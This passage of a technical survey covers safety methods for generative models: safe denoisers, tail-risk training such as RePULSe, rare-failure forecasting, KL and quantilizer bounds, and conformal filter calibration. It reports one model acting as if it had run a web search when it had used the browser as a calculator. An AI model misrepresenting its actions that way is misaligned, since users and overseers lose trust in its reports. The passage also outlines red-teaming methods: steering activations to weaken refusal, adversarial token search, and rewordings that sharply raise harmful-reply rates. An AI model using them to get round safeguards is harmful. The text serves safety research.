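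In *Initialization is Half the Battle*, Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026) drew ten starting noises for each of 1,000 prompts and measured the initial gap between the prompted and unprompted estimates. Prompts with larger gaps produced less varied images, but the rank correlation was only moderate (−0.4), and some of it may come from prompts that leave less room for variety. To increase variety, the paper's method applies a soft tilt to the noise that makes starting points with a large gap less likely. On an artificial distribution with nine peaks, ordinary starting noise reached five and the tilted noise reached all nine.

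Karczewski and colleagues tested a reward tilt without classifier-free guidance on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their model generates each image together with an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. A public predictor of how attractive people find an image is a linear function of this embedding, so they can tilt towards attractive images by changing the denoiser's inputs. In the table, precision is the share of generated images that closely resemble some real photograph of the same class, and diversity is one minus the average similarity between images of a class. Real photographs held back from the test scored 0.87 on precision.

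| Method | Attractiveness | Precision | Diversity | GPU seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 4.71 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Altered inputs, β = 3.5 | 5.37 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Best of 16 | 5.41 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Altered inputs, β = 12 | 5.81 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 16 particles, β = 10 | 5.79 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 4.8 |

Up to β = 3.5, the low-compute method matched the exact tilt, which the researchers estimated by reweighting untilted images. Beyond that, the images became less realistic and less consistent with the embeddings the model generated. The similarity between the generated embedding and the embedding of the finished image was 0.82 without a tilt, 0.81 at β = 3.5 and 0.72 at β = 10. At β = 10, the generated embeddings scored about nine standard deviations above normal for their class, and the finished images no longer matched them.

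Sequential Monte Carlo reached almost the same attractiveness as the strongest tilt in the table, with much less loss of precision. It only selects among images that the untilted denoiser produces, so most of the tilt's loss of precision probably comes from giving the denoiser inputs unlike any in its training data. An output score computed from the embedding alone would not reveal this problem.

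The diversity column is harder to interpret. The lower-compute method's scores barely differ given standard errors of about 0.03, and a high score isn't always good, because distorted images also differ from each other. Repeating each denoising step four times without any tilt showed a clearer trade-off, raising precision from 0.62 to 0.73 and lowering diversity from 0.55 to 0.49.

An accurate tilt can also fail to produce the intended images. The same researchers tilted another model, Kandinsky 2.2, towards the embedding of a painting to get pictures of the prompt in the painting's style. At the best tilt strength, 48% of the images showed both the prompt and the style, compared with 89% when the researchers averaged the two embeddings. The tilted images tended to either keep the prompt or reproduce the painting, because a tilt changes how often each kind of image occurs and doesn't particularly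 tend to blend them.

### Pushing away from unwanted content

Guidance with a negative scale, γ = −s, pushes every image away from an unwanted concept c. The guided estimate becomes D(x) + s × (D(x) − D(x | c)). Many image programs offer a variant called a negative prompt, which replaces the unprompted estimate in the usual formula with an estimate for the unwanted text.

This formula implies the target p(x) p(c | x)^(−s), which is a strange one for removing outputs. Suppose the concept is nudity, and a classifier gives a beach scene a probability of 1% and a brick wall 0.01%. Both images are acceptable, but at s = 2 the weight p(c | x)^(−s) is 100², or 10,000, times larger for the wall than for the beach. An image that certainly shows nudity has a weight of 1, which is the lowest possible but not zero. Negative guidance therefore distorts the distribution of acceptable images a great deal.

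*Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed scale with a weight that depends on the current noisy image. The method uses a set of examples to avoid, such as explicit pictures, copyrighted works or photographs of someone who doesn't want to appear in the model's outputs. It needs no retraining or text description of the unwanted content.

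The theorem assumes that the training data divide cleanly into safe and unsafe images. Let u be the probability that a noisy image x came from an unsafe one. The ordinary denoiser averages over both groups, so

D(x) = (1 − u) × D_safe(x) + u × D_unsafe(x).

Solving for the safe part gives

D_safe(x) = D(x) + (u/(1 − u)) × (D(x) − D_unsafe(x)).

This looks like negative guidance, but the scale is now the odds that the image is heading somewhere unsafe. If u = 0.001 the correction is about a thousandth of the difference, so harmless images pass almost untouched. If u = 0.5 the weight is 1, and if u = 0.99 it is 99. With exact values, the sampler produces the truncated distribution. The correction is smooth at every step although the result is a hard exclusion. (The exact correction for constrained decoding does the same job one token at a time.)

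The method has to approximate both quantities in the formula. It can estimate D_unsafe by averaging the unsafe examples, giving more weight to those that could plausibly have turned into x. The odds are harder to compute because they require a comparison with every safe image in the training data at every step. The method replaces them with the average likelihood of x under the unsafe examples, multiplied by a constant that the developer tunes. It also assumes that unsafe images are a small minority, and it applies the correction only early in generation because correcting later degrades the image.

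At u = 0.5, the correct weight is 1. A weight of 0.2 leaves an estimate that is still 40% unsafe, and a weight of 3 gives twice the safe average minus the unsafe one, which may not resemble any real image. Kim and colleagues report that their method is safer than earlier ones on CoPro, a large collection of test prompts, and needs less compute for sampling. These results are evidence about the tuned approximation, whereas the theorem describes the exact version.

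### The safe denoiser for text

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) adapt the method in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* to language models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. For each unsafe example, the program has to estimate the probability that blanking out some of its words would produce the current draft. If each word survives with probability α, this is the product of α for every word that matches and 1 − α for every blank.

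Under the exact rule, the likelihood is zero as soon as one visible word differs from the example, so the rule would only steer away from word-for-word copies. That could be enough to stop a model from reciting a private document, but not from paraphrasing dangerous advice. The program uses a looser likelihood, scaled by the length of the text. This lets it steer away from inexact matches too, but it no longer follows the theorem exactly.

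Yusuf and colleagues report far fewer unsafe outputs in tests of hazardous content, memorised text and jailbreaks, with little loss of fluency. The benefit levelled off at about 500 to 1,000 unsafe examples. That makes the method practical, but it suggests that adding more examples won't prevent the remaining unsafe outputs.

A successor, *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026), corrects the output only at positions where the model's internal state is closer to the average for harmful replies than to the average for harmless ones. The paper reports a better balance of safety, quality and compute. It also states that the earlier program "offers no theoretical safety guarantees", because its weight is approximate. The new version has its own theorem, but the theorem requires the strength of the correction at each position to equal the true odds, and a tuned constant will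 generally not equal them.

### Lost variety after reward training

Language models that generate text from left to right also lose variety, usually after training with a reward. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) studied this with a seven-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs. They trained it on about 10,000 problems, with a reward of 1 if the proof checker Lean accepted a proof and 0 otherwise, and tested it on 200 more.

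The model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did much better than the original on a single attempt, but the original overtook it when each model had 16 attempts at a problem. To see how this can happen, suppose one model always solves one of two problems and never the other. Its success rate is 50% however many attempts it gets. A model that solves each problem one time in ten succeeds on 10% of single attempts but has an 81% chance with 16. In the test, many problems of medium difficulty became easy for the GRPO model, but it could no longer solve some hard ones that the original occasionally solved. On one problem, it wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

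Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the loss of diversity comes from how training measures the distance to the target distribution, not from the target itself. Their target is the truncated distribution p_A, here the original model's correct proofs in their original proportions. A strong tilt towards a pass-or-fail reward has nearly the same target, so the two approaches differ in how they measure distance. Reinforcement learning in effect uses KL(q‖p_A), where q is the trained model.

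Suppose a problem has two correct proofs, each with probability 0.5 under the target distribution. One model writes only the first proof. Another writes each correct proof 45% of the time and a wrong proof 10% of the time.

| Model | KL(q‖p_A), nats | KL(p_A‖q), nats |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first proof | 0.69 | infinite |
| Both proofs, 10% wrong | infinite | 0.11 |

The first measure forgives a missing proof and cannot tolerate a wrong one, while the second does the reverse. The researchers use a family of measures between the two, with a setting α that runs from 0 for KL(p_A‖q) to 1 for KL(q‖p_A). For α below 1, the reward for a correct proof is

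(p_A(x)/q(x))^(1−α) − 1,

up to a maximum of 10, and a wrong proof gets −1. At α = 0.25, a correct proof that the model writes a quarter as often as it should earns 1.8, and one at the right frequency earns 0. Close to α = 1, all correct proofs earn nearly the same, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

With α = 0.999, the model was about as accurate as GRPO on a single attempt and generally outperformed it when given more attempts. With α = 0.25, it was less accurate on a single attempt, though still much better than the original model. It solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method in the comparison, and only three problems became unsolvable.

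Part of this advantage comes from the choice of baseline, a standard GRPO run with no KL penalty, which is the setting where the theory predicts the worst collapse. A GRPO run with a tilt strength of 10 kept much more variety, although α = 0.25 still beat it. The experiments also don't show whether the measure helps because it has a better optimum or because it leads training along a better path, and they covered only one model on one kind of task.

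The loss of strictness matters more for removing outputs than for proving theorems. A wrong proof does no harm because Lean rejects it, so a model can write some wrong proofs if this makes its proofs more varied. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that the same looseness could be worse in a model that developers are training to follow a safety policy. A developer could also run the verifier on finished outputs, but few kinds of harmful text have a verifier as dependable as Lean.

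## Rare but severe outputs

Some outputs are so harmful that even a tiny share of them matters when a model has many users. Suppose a service sends a billion replies a day and its base model produces a severe one with probability p(B) = 0.0001, or about 100,000 a day. Reducing that to one a day requires cutting the probability by a factor of 100,000, to one in a billion.

A tilt can reduce severe replies by a factor of 100,000 if it leaves acceptable replies alone and gives every severe reply a penalty βE of at least ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats. A filter can do the same if it misses only one severe reply in 100,000 and raises few false alarms. Even if the tilt's score misses only one severe reply in a thousand, giving it no penalty, about 100 a day remain however large β is.

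Many scores run from 0 to 1, which limits a tilt even if the score is perfect. The weights of two outputs then differ by a factor of at most exp(β), so a tilt strength of β = 10 can lower the odds of a severe reply by a factor of at most about 22,000. In this example, that still leaves four or five severe replies a day. Raising β to 11.5 would cut that to about one a day, but it would also magnify any scoring errors among the acceptable replies.

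Developers can combine the two methods. A tilt that makes severe replies 1,000 times rarer, followed by a filter that misses 1% of them, gives the required factor of 100,000 if the filter works equally well on the severe replies that remain after the tilt. That assumption is doubtful because the remaining replies are disproportionately ones whose severity score was too low, and a filter trained on similar examples may miss them too. If both the score and the filter miss card numbers written in words, and 1% of the severe replies take that form, 1,000 a day get through.

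It is also hard to check that a filter is good enough. If it catches all of n severe test replies, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 severe test replies, and they have to resemble the ones the model would produce.

### Weighting outputs by severity

Severe outputs are not all equally severe. Let s(x) be the harm that output x does, for example the number of card numbers it discloses. The average harm per reply after a tilt is

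Σ p(x) s(x) exp(−βE(x)) / Z.

Suppose the shop's assistant can disclose one, a thousand, or a million card numbers, and the base model makes each of these disclosures once in a million replies. A score from 0 to 1 gives the three disclosures energies of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, so their penalties at β = 10 are 8, 9 and 10 nats. An alternative energy grows with the logarithm of the number of cards and gives penalties of 8, 14.9 and 21.8 nats. The table shows how many card numbers leak per million replies.

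| Cards in the reply | Base model | Score from 0 to 1 | Logarithmic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 45 | 0.0003 |

The bounded score penalises the largest leak most, but that leak still accounts for more than 99% of the remaining harm. At a billion replies a day, that is an average of about 45,000 leaked card numbers a day.

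When the base model produces mild and severe outputs equally often, each output's share of the harm is proportional to s(x) exp(−βE(x)). The penalty βE must therefore grow at least as fast as ln s(x), or the worst outputs will account for most of the harm. A real model may already produce the worst outputs less often, which relaxes the requirement, but a developer who relies on this needs to know how much less often. An energy that grows this way has no upper limit, but like any non-negative energy, it avoids the problem of heavy-tailed reward errors.

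For a filter, each output's miss rate takes the place of exp(−βE(x)). One detector might miss 3% of the single-card replies and nothing else, while another misses 3% of the million-card replies and nothing else. Both miss 1% of disclosures overall, but the first lets through 0.03 card numbers per million replies and the second lets through 30,000. A filter needs its lowest miss rate on the most severe outputs, and the overall miss rate does not show whether it has that.

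### The average and the worst cases

Reward training normally maximises the average reward, so good replies can offset terrible ones. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this objection to limits on average toxicity. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes a similar one for flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, and argues that an average gives "too weak an incentive" to improve the worst outcomes.

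Both papers use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst share α of replies. The cut-off for this share is called the value at risk, which *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the smallest reward z such that a reply's reward is z or less with probability at least α.

In the earlier example of four replies, the second model had a lower average energy than the base model but disclosed card numbers in 1% of replies instead of 0.01%. The worst 1% of the second model's replies are all disclosures, so their average energy is 8. The worst 1% of the base model's replies are nearly all rude ones, with an average energy of 3.05. The second model is therefore better than the base model by average energy but worse by CVaR.

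*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* trains on the worst replies in this way. Training begins with all the data so the model learns to write successful replies, not just inoffensive ones. The paper reports its models avoided toxic text when given toxic prompts and also did better than ordinary reward training over all prompts.

CVaR's sensitivity depends on the choice of α. In the base model's worst 1% of replies, rudeness contributes 97% of the energy and disclosure only 3%, so training on CVaR at α = 0.01 would mostly make the assistant more polite. Concentrating on disclosures would require an α of about 0.0001, but then only one reply in 10,000 counts, and a program that samples replies from the model has to discard the rest. Zhao and colleagues consider this waste a central difficulty of CVaR training.

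### Counting rare failures

Testing has the same trouble with rare events as training. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe one of the larger efforts to measure misbehaviour before a release. They took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used automatic graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later saw in real use.

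The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated and real environments, an engineering problem they may be able to fix.

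The limit on rare events is more fundamental. The researchers set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 0.003% of replies, or 30,000 cases a day at a billion replies a day. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million simulated ones; the chance is about 10%.

Drawing many replies to the same request reveals harmful ones that greedy decoding misses. The table shows the share of Angell and colleagues' 313 harmful requests that drew a harmful reply, first with greedy decoding and then at least once in 10,000 random draws. It adds the other four models they tested to the earlier figures for Llama-3.1-8B.

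| Model | Greedy decoding | At least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 draws per request, and to more after that.

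The last column counts requests that drew at least one harmful reply, so it overstates how often these models give one. If each reply to a request has a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply in 10,000. Likewise, an automatic judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would report a harmful reply for 63% of requests even if the model never gave one. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that the judge errs less often than that, since a uniform error rate above about one in 50,000 would by itself have produced a higher figure. But errors at a lower rate could still account for some of these cases, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

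### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation and still can't measure probabilities much below one in 10,000. Importance sampling needs fewer draws because it samples from a different model, called the proposal, that produces harmful replies more often. For each harmful reply, the program divides the reply's probability under the original model by its probability under the proposal. It then adds up these ratios and divides the sum by the total number of draws, including the harmless ones. The result is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every harmful reply the original model can.

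Suppose the real probability of a harmful reply is one in 10,000, and the proposal makes each harmful reply 5,000 times as likely. Half of the proposal's replies are then harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/5,000 in the estimate. A thousand draws contain about 500 harmful replies, so the estimate is 500 × (1/5,000) / 1,000, or one in 10,000, with a typical error of about 3%. Direct sampling would need about 10 million draws for the same accuracy.

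Real proposals don't raise the probability of every harmful reply by the same factor, so the ratios vary and a few of them can dominate the sum. The ideal proposal would be the original model truncated to the harmful set B, which is the opposite of hard exclusion. Every ratio would then equal p(B), so a single draw would be enough to find it. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly when B is rare, so researchers approximate it.

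Angell and colleagues make their proposal using activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations as it writes. They compare the average activations for harmful and harmless requests and partly remove the difference, which weakens the model's tendency to refuse. They then bring the proposal back towards the original model by mixing in some of the original's token probabilities and by letting the original take over after the first few tokens. A program uses a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to apply each adjustment.

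With this proposal, 1,000 draws gave roughly the same estimates as 10,000 direct ones, and 500 were enough to measure probabilities around one in 10,000. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws. It requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. It can also underestimate the risk if the proposal rarely produces some type of unwanted output that the model can produce, because the sample will probably leave it out.

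The savings allowed the researchers to test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without tricks and generally without changing the meaning. One original asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million. For a version asking how such beliefs can be "most potently spread", it was 19%. This is an extreme case, the most harmful of 25 rewrites, but shifts of several powers of ten were common. A low p(B) for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that p(B) will be low when someone else words the same request differently.

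### From tested prompts to untested ones

A service's risk depends on all the prompts it receives, and the few most dangerous ones may contribute most of it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use a small test to predict how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment. They estimate the probability of a bad output for each test prompt and look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts.

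The forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability of an unwanted output by the same fraction. Suppose this probability is typically 10⁻⁸ for the worst of 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ for the worst of 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400, for 100,000. A test that drew only one reply to each of 100 prompts would not have revealed this risk.

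The researchers fit this relationship to the ten highest values in a test set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test prompts. However, forecasts based on ten data points are fragile, and the method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts.

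In most experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, because estimating the probability of any harmful reply would have taken too many draws. Importance sampling makes that broader estimate more practical. Angell and colleagues used it on 30% of their rewritten requests to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. This was an easier test, however, because the 70% was only about twice as large a group and probably contained rewrites of the same requests.

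### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also start from a less safe version of the model, but they use a series of blends between it and the original. At every step, their method takes a weighted average of the two models' logits (the scores for each possible next token before softmax), with weight t on the original and 1 − t on the less safe version. The blend goes from the less safe model at t = 0 to the original at t = 1.

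The program measures how often each blend complies with a harmful request, starting with blends that comply often. Below a compliance rate of about 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as t increases, so the program extends that line to t = 1, which is the original model. If the rate is 10% at t = 0.5, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.7, the program estimates a rate of one in a million for the original model, using a few hundred or a few thousand draws.

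The test used Qwen 3 4B and harmful requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 draws. The method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer draws, and it outperformed importance sampling.

The comparison measures how well a method ranks requests, not how accurate its probabilities are. Making every estimate ten times too low would not change the score. The importance sampling in the comparison also drew directly from the less safe model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to control the ratios, so the gap might be smaller against their full method. Nobody has explained why the line should be straight, and Pernice and Aranguri say it may not be in other settings.

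When severity is a matter of degree, a program can approach the rare event in stages, without a second version of the model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measure how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long reply. They draw 1,000 random prompts, keep the 10% with the longest replies, generate variations on them whose replies are at least as long, and repeat. Each stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

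For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-offs after three stages were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final group reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability of reaching the target, based on 3,700 queries, is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%. The prompts were strings of loosely related tokens that ordinary users would rarely type, and changing how the program generated them changed some estimates for other models by up to a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates to expect in real use.

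### Why reward training stops improving the tail

Ordinary reward training becomes less effective at removing a failure as the failure gets rarer, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only if the model produces that reply during training. Zhao and colleagues point out that a bad reply missing from a training batch can become less likely only indirectly, either because other replies gain probability or because the model generalises from similar replies.

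One experiment used batches of 250 replies, for a total of about 400,000 in a full training run. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about once every 40 batches, while a one-in-a-million failure would probably never appear during the run.

The slowdown is severe even in the simplest case, where a model chooses among a fixed list of outputs and training takes plain gradient steps. Training pushes against a bad output in proportion to how often the model produces it, so the logarithm of the output's probability falls at a rate proportional to the probability itself. Each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many steps as the one before. If going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 takes an hour, going from one in 1,000 to one in a million takes about 1,100 hours.

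A larger penalty for bad replies speeds this up but doesn't change the pattern, because the model still has to produce a bad reply before the penalty can apply. Training on CVaR with the model's own samples has the same limitation.

### RePULSe

In RePULSe, Zhao and colleagues' remedy, the second model that looks for bad replies is a proposal. It tries to follow the distribution

σ(x) ∝ q(x) exp(−κ r(x)),

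where q is the main model as it currently stands, r is the reward and κ is a positive number. The factor q(x) keeps the proposal looking for bad replies that the main model might actually give, and the target moves as the main model improves.

A training step for one prompt runs as follows:

1. The proposal writes several replies, and a reward model scores them.
2. The program updates the proposal to follow σ more closely.
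3. It weights each of these replies by q(x) exp(−κ r(x)) divided by the proposal's probability for it, which corrects for the proposal's remaining errors.
4. The main model writes its own replies, and the reward model scores those too.
5. The program updates the main model, using both sets of replies.

The main model's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

−(average reward under q) + c × (average of ln q(x) over replies from σ).

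The first part is ordinary reward training. The second part lowers the probability of the replies the proposal found, and c sets its weight. Because the loss contains ln q(x) rather than q(x), the push against a bad reply doesn't weaken as the reply gets rarer. In the simple case above, each step would divide the reply's probability by about the same factor.

That push does not stop on its own, so c has to be chosen carefully. Setting it too high hurt average performance, and setting it too low left the bad replies in place. The best values were usually between 0.1 and 0.2.

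The proposal has to produce many kinds of bad reply, not just the easiest one. The program therefore trains it to minimise KL(σ‖proposal), because minimising KL(proposal‖σ) could result in a proposal that repeats a single insult.

Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the tilt with a truncation, so that σ contained only replies with a reward below some threshold, but this did worse. They suspect the tilt always directs the proposal towards lower rewards, whereas the truncation gives it nothing to learn from when no reply in the batch falls below the threshold. Another variant used ordinary reinforcement learning on the proposal's replies. Because nearly all of these were bad, it raised the probability of the least bad ones, and the main model learned to write poor replies.

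### What RePULSe achieved

Besides the two-token test described earlier, Zhao and colleagues tried RePULSe on a 135-million-parameter model that generated up to 20 tokens and on Llama-3.2-1B, which generated up to 100. They trained both models on 20,000 prompts, some of them designed to provoke harmful replies. For the smaller model, rewards ranged from about −7 to 7, and a reply counted as bad if its reward fell below −5. For Llama, rewards ranged from about −10 to 10, and the threshold was −7.

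These tests included a KL penalty, so the optimum is a tilt, which still gives bad replies some probability. A model that produces fewer bad replies than this optimum therefore has a lower average of reward minus penalty. For Llama, the tilt strength was 0.5 and the reward range was about 20, so the tilt could change the odds between two replies by a factor of at most exp(10), or about 22,000, the same as in the bounded-score example.

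RePULSe improved this trade-off among models with few bad replies. For the same rate of bad replies, it achieved a better average than ordinary reward training, training with extra penalties for low rewards, or a version of RePULSe that drew the bad replies from the main model itself. Measuring the worst cases by CVaR led to similar conclusions. Every method used the same total number of replies, but RePULSe needs two sets per step, so it made half as many updates to the main model. Its lead was larger when all methods made the same number of updates.

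RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. The researchers took ten harmful prompts and used a standard search program to choose ten extra tokens for each, meant to provoke a bad reply. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 replies was bad. Fewer attacks succeeded against RePULSe models than against other models with similar average performance, although for Llama this was clear only at higher values of c. Ten prompts are too few to show how large the benefit is.

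RePULSe's lead also depends on how far training has progressed. With weaker KL penalties, where models take longer to settle, ordinary training with twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake it eventually, but they didn't have the computing power to test this. A capable proposal model would also be dangerous if someone stole or leaked it, because its training rewards harmful replies.

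Even the larger tests were too small to measure the failure rates that matter for a service that sends a billion replies a day. Each trained model wrote 50,000 test replies in the first setting and 10,000 in the second, too few to detect a failure rate of one in a million. The reward model's scores guided the training and also determined which test replies counted as bad. If a dangerous reply got a high score, training would not have steered the proposal toward it, and the results would not have counted it as bad.

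## What can be guaranteed

Tests of ordinary size usually miss failures that happen once in a million replies. A proof can cover them, but only if its assumptions hold for the system in use. Some existing proofs limit the probability of one particular output for every possible prompt, while others limit only an average over prompts like those already seen.

### What a KL budget allows

A tilt with finite energies never reduces a probability to zero. If no energy exceeds E_max, every output keeps at least exp(−βE_max) times its base probability, because no weight is smaller than that and Z is at most 1. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that most safety training has this property, since it changes the probabilities of outputs without changing which outputs are possible. They also put filters around real models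 and found that the rate of harmful replies fell as the filters did more work, then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence for a lower limit, because they identified harm by keywords, which can count a harmless reply that mentions an attack.

Tilting also puts an upper limit on the probability of B. If every output in B has an energy of at least e, then q(B) is at most p(B) exp(−βe)/Z. This bound holds for any prompt where the score meets that condition, but nobody can prove that a learned score meets it.

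Suppose a developer knows only that training kept KL(q‖p) within some budget κ. Grouping outputs into B and everything else can't increase the divergence, so

q(B) ln(q(B)/p(B)) + (1 − q(B)) ln((1 − q(B))/(1 − p(B))) ≤ κ.

The left side contains q(B) ln(1/p(B)), a second term that is never negative, and the sum q(B) ln q(B) + (1 − q(B)) ln(1 − q(B)), which is never below −ln 2. Therefore

q(B) ≤ (κ + ln 2) / ln(1/p(B)).

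For p(B) = 0.000001 and κ = 1, the limit is 1.69/13.8, or about 0.12. This is slightly loose, and solving the first inequality exactly gives 0.095. A model can therefore stay within one nat of the base model and produce a one-in-a-million output 95,000 times as often. Starting from a rarer output hardly helps, because the limit depends on the logarithm of p(B). For a one-in-a-trillion output, the limit is still 0.06. Even a budget of 0.01 nats allows the probability of a one-in-a-million output to rise to about 0.16%.

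An exact tilt that penalises B wouldn't use its allowed divergence this way. The bound matters when the score misrates B or when training has missed its target. It also applies to one prompt at a time, whereas training usually controls the average divergence over the training prompts. An average of 1 nat allows 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred, and on that prompt the formula's upper limit on the probability of B is above 1, so it has no effect.

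### Truncation and quantilizers

Truncation has a much stronger property. If it keeps a share s of the base distribution, each output's new probability is either zero or p(x)/s. So for any set B, including one that the developer never thought of,

q(B) ≤ p(B)/s.

A truncation with a KL divergence of 1 nat keeps 37% of the distribution, so it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to at most 2.7 in a million, however wrong the detector is. Best-of-n sampling can raise an output's probability to at most n times its base value, since an output can't be selected unless it appears among the n draws.

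Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) is a proposed AI agent design based on this bound. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the institute where Taylor worked, explains the motivation with a program told to win money on the stock market. If the program simply maximises its winnings, nothing in its goal stops it from crashing the market. A quantilizer instead starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the trades that people make. It ranks the actions by the stated goal, then picks one at random from the top share s of the distribution, keeping the actions' relative probabilities the same.

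Let c(x) be any non-negative cost. Since no action becomes more than 1/s times as likely,

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/s) × average cost under the base distribution.

The bound holds even if c is unknown. If one human trade in a million causes a crash, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% causes one at most once in 10,000 trades, even if every disastrous trade ranks near the top. Among all distributions that satisfy the same cap on each action's probability, the quantilizer has the highest average score because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

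The cap applies to each choice separately. An agent that picks from the top 10% on each of ten days can make a particular ten-day sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was. Choosing a whole ten-day plan at once keeps the factor at 10, but then the agent has to search complete plans for a good one.

The main objection is that the base distribution may itself be unsafe. The guarantee only limits harm relative to that distribution, so if the base model answers some request harmfully once in a thousand replies, harmful replies could make up 10% of the top 1%. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change that base rate by several powers of ten, and users choose the wording. The extra selection may also not be worthwhile. *When to use quantilization* argues that it beats plain imitation of the base distribution only if some fairly common actions are substantially better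 than the typical one.

### Calibrating a filter on labelled examples

The truncation bound stops a filter from making things much worse. To show that a filter makes things better, a developer needs evidence about its misses. Conformal calibration turns a set of labelled examples into a guarantee without assuming that the detector is any good. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, give the general rule, which works as follows for a filter that refuses whenever it flags a reply:

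1. Collect n prompts from the service's traffic, generate a reply to each, and have people label the unwanted replies. These examples must play no part in training the detector.
2. For each possible threshold, count the unwanted replies that the filter would have released. Call this number m.
3. Use the least strict threshold for which (m + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, the failure rate that the developer is willing to accept.

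The chance that the next prompt will lead to an unwanted reply being released is then at most α. With 999 examples and α = 1%, the developer can use any threshold that lets through nine or fewer unwanted replies.

The proof starts with a hypothetical threshold chosen from all n + 1 examples, as if the next reply had also been labeled. It assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The next reply is then no more likely than any other to be among the failures, so its chance of failing under this threshold is at most α. The real threshold is at least as strict, because the added 1 in step 3 counts the next reply as a failure in advance.

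Because of that added 1, the fraction is never below 1/(n + 1), so a guarantee of one in a million requires 999,999 labelled replies. Overman and Bayati use the same rule to decide when a helpful model can act alone and when it must consult a more cautious one. They need only a few hundred examples, but with 300 they cannot guarantee a failure rate below about 0.3%.

The guarantee covers the failure rate averaged over prompts, so a filter with a guaranteed rate of 1% could fail on every prompt of a kind that makes up 1% of the traffic. The rate is also averaged over the samples of labelled examples that the developer could have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold with a failure rate above the guaranteed one.

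### Calibrating for the worst cases

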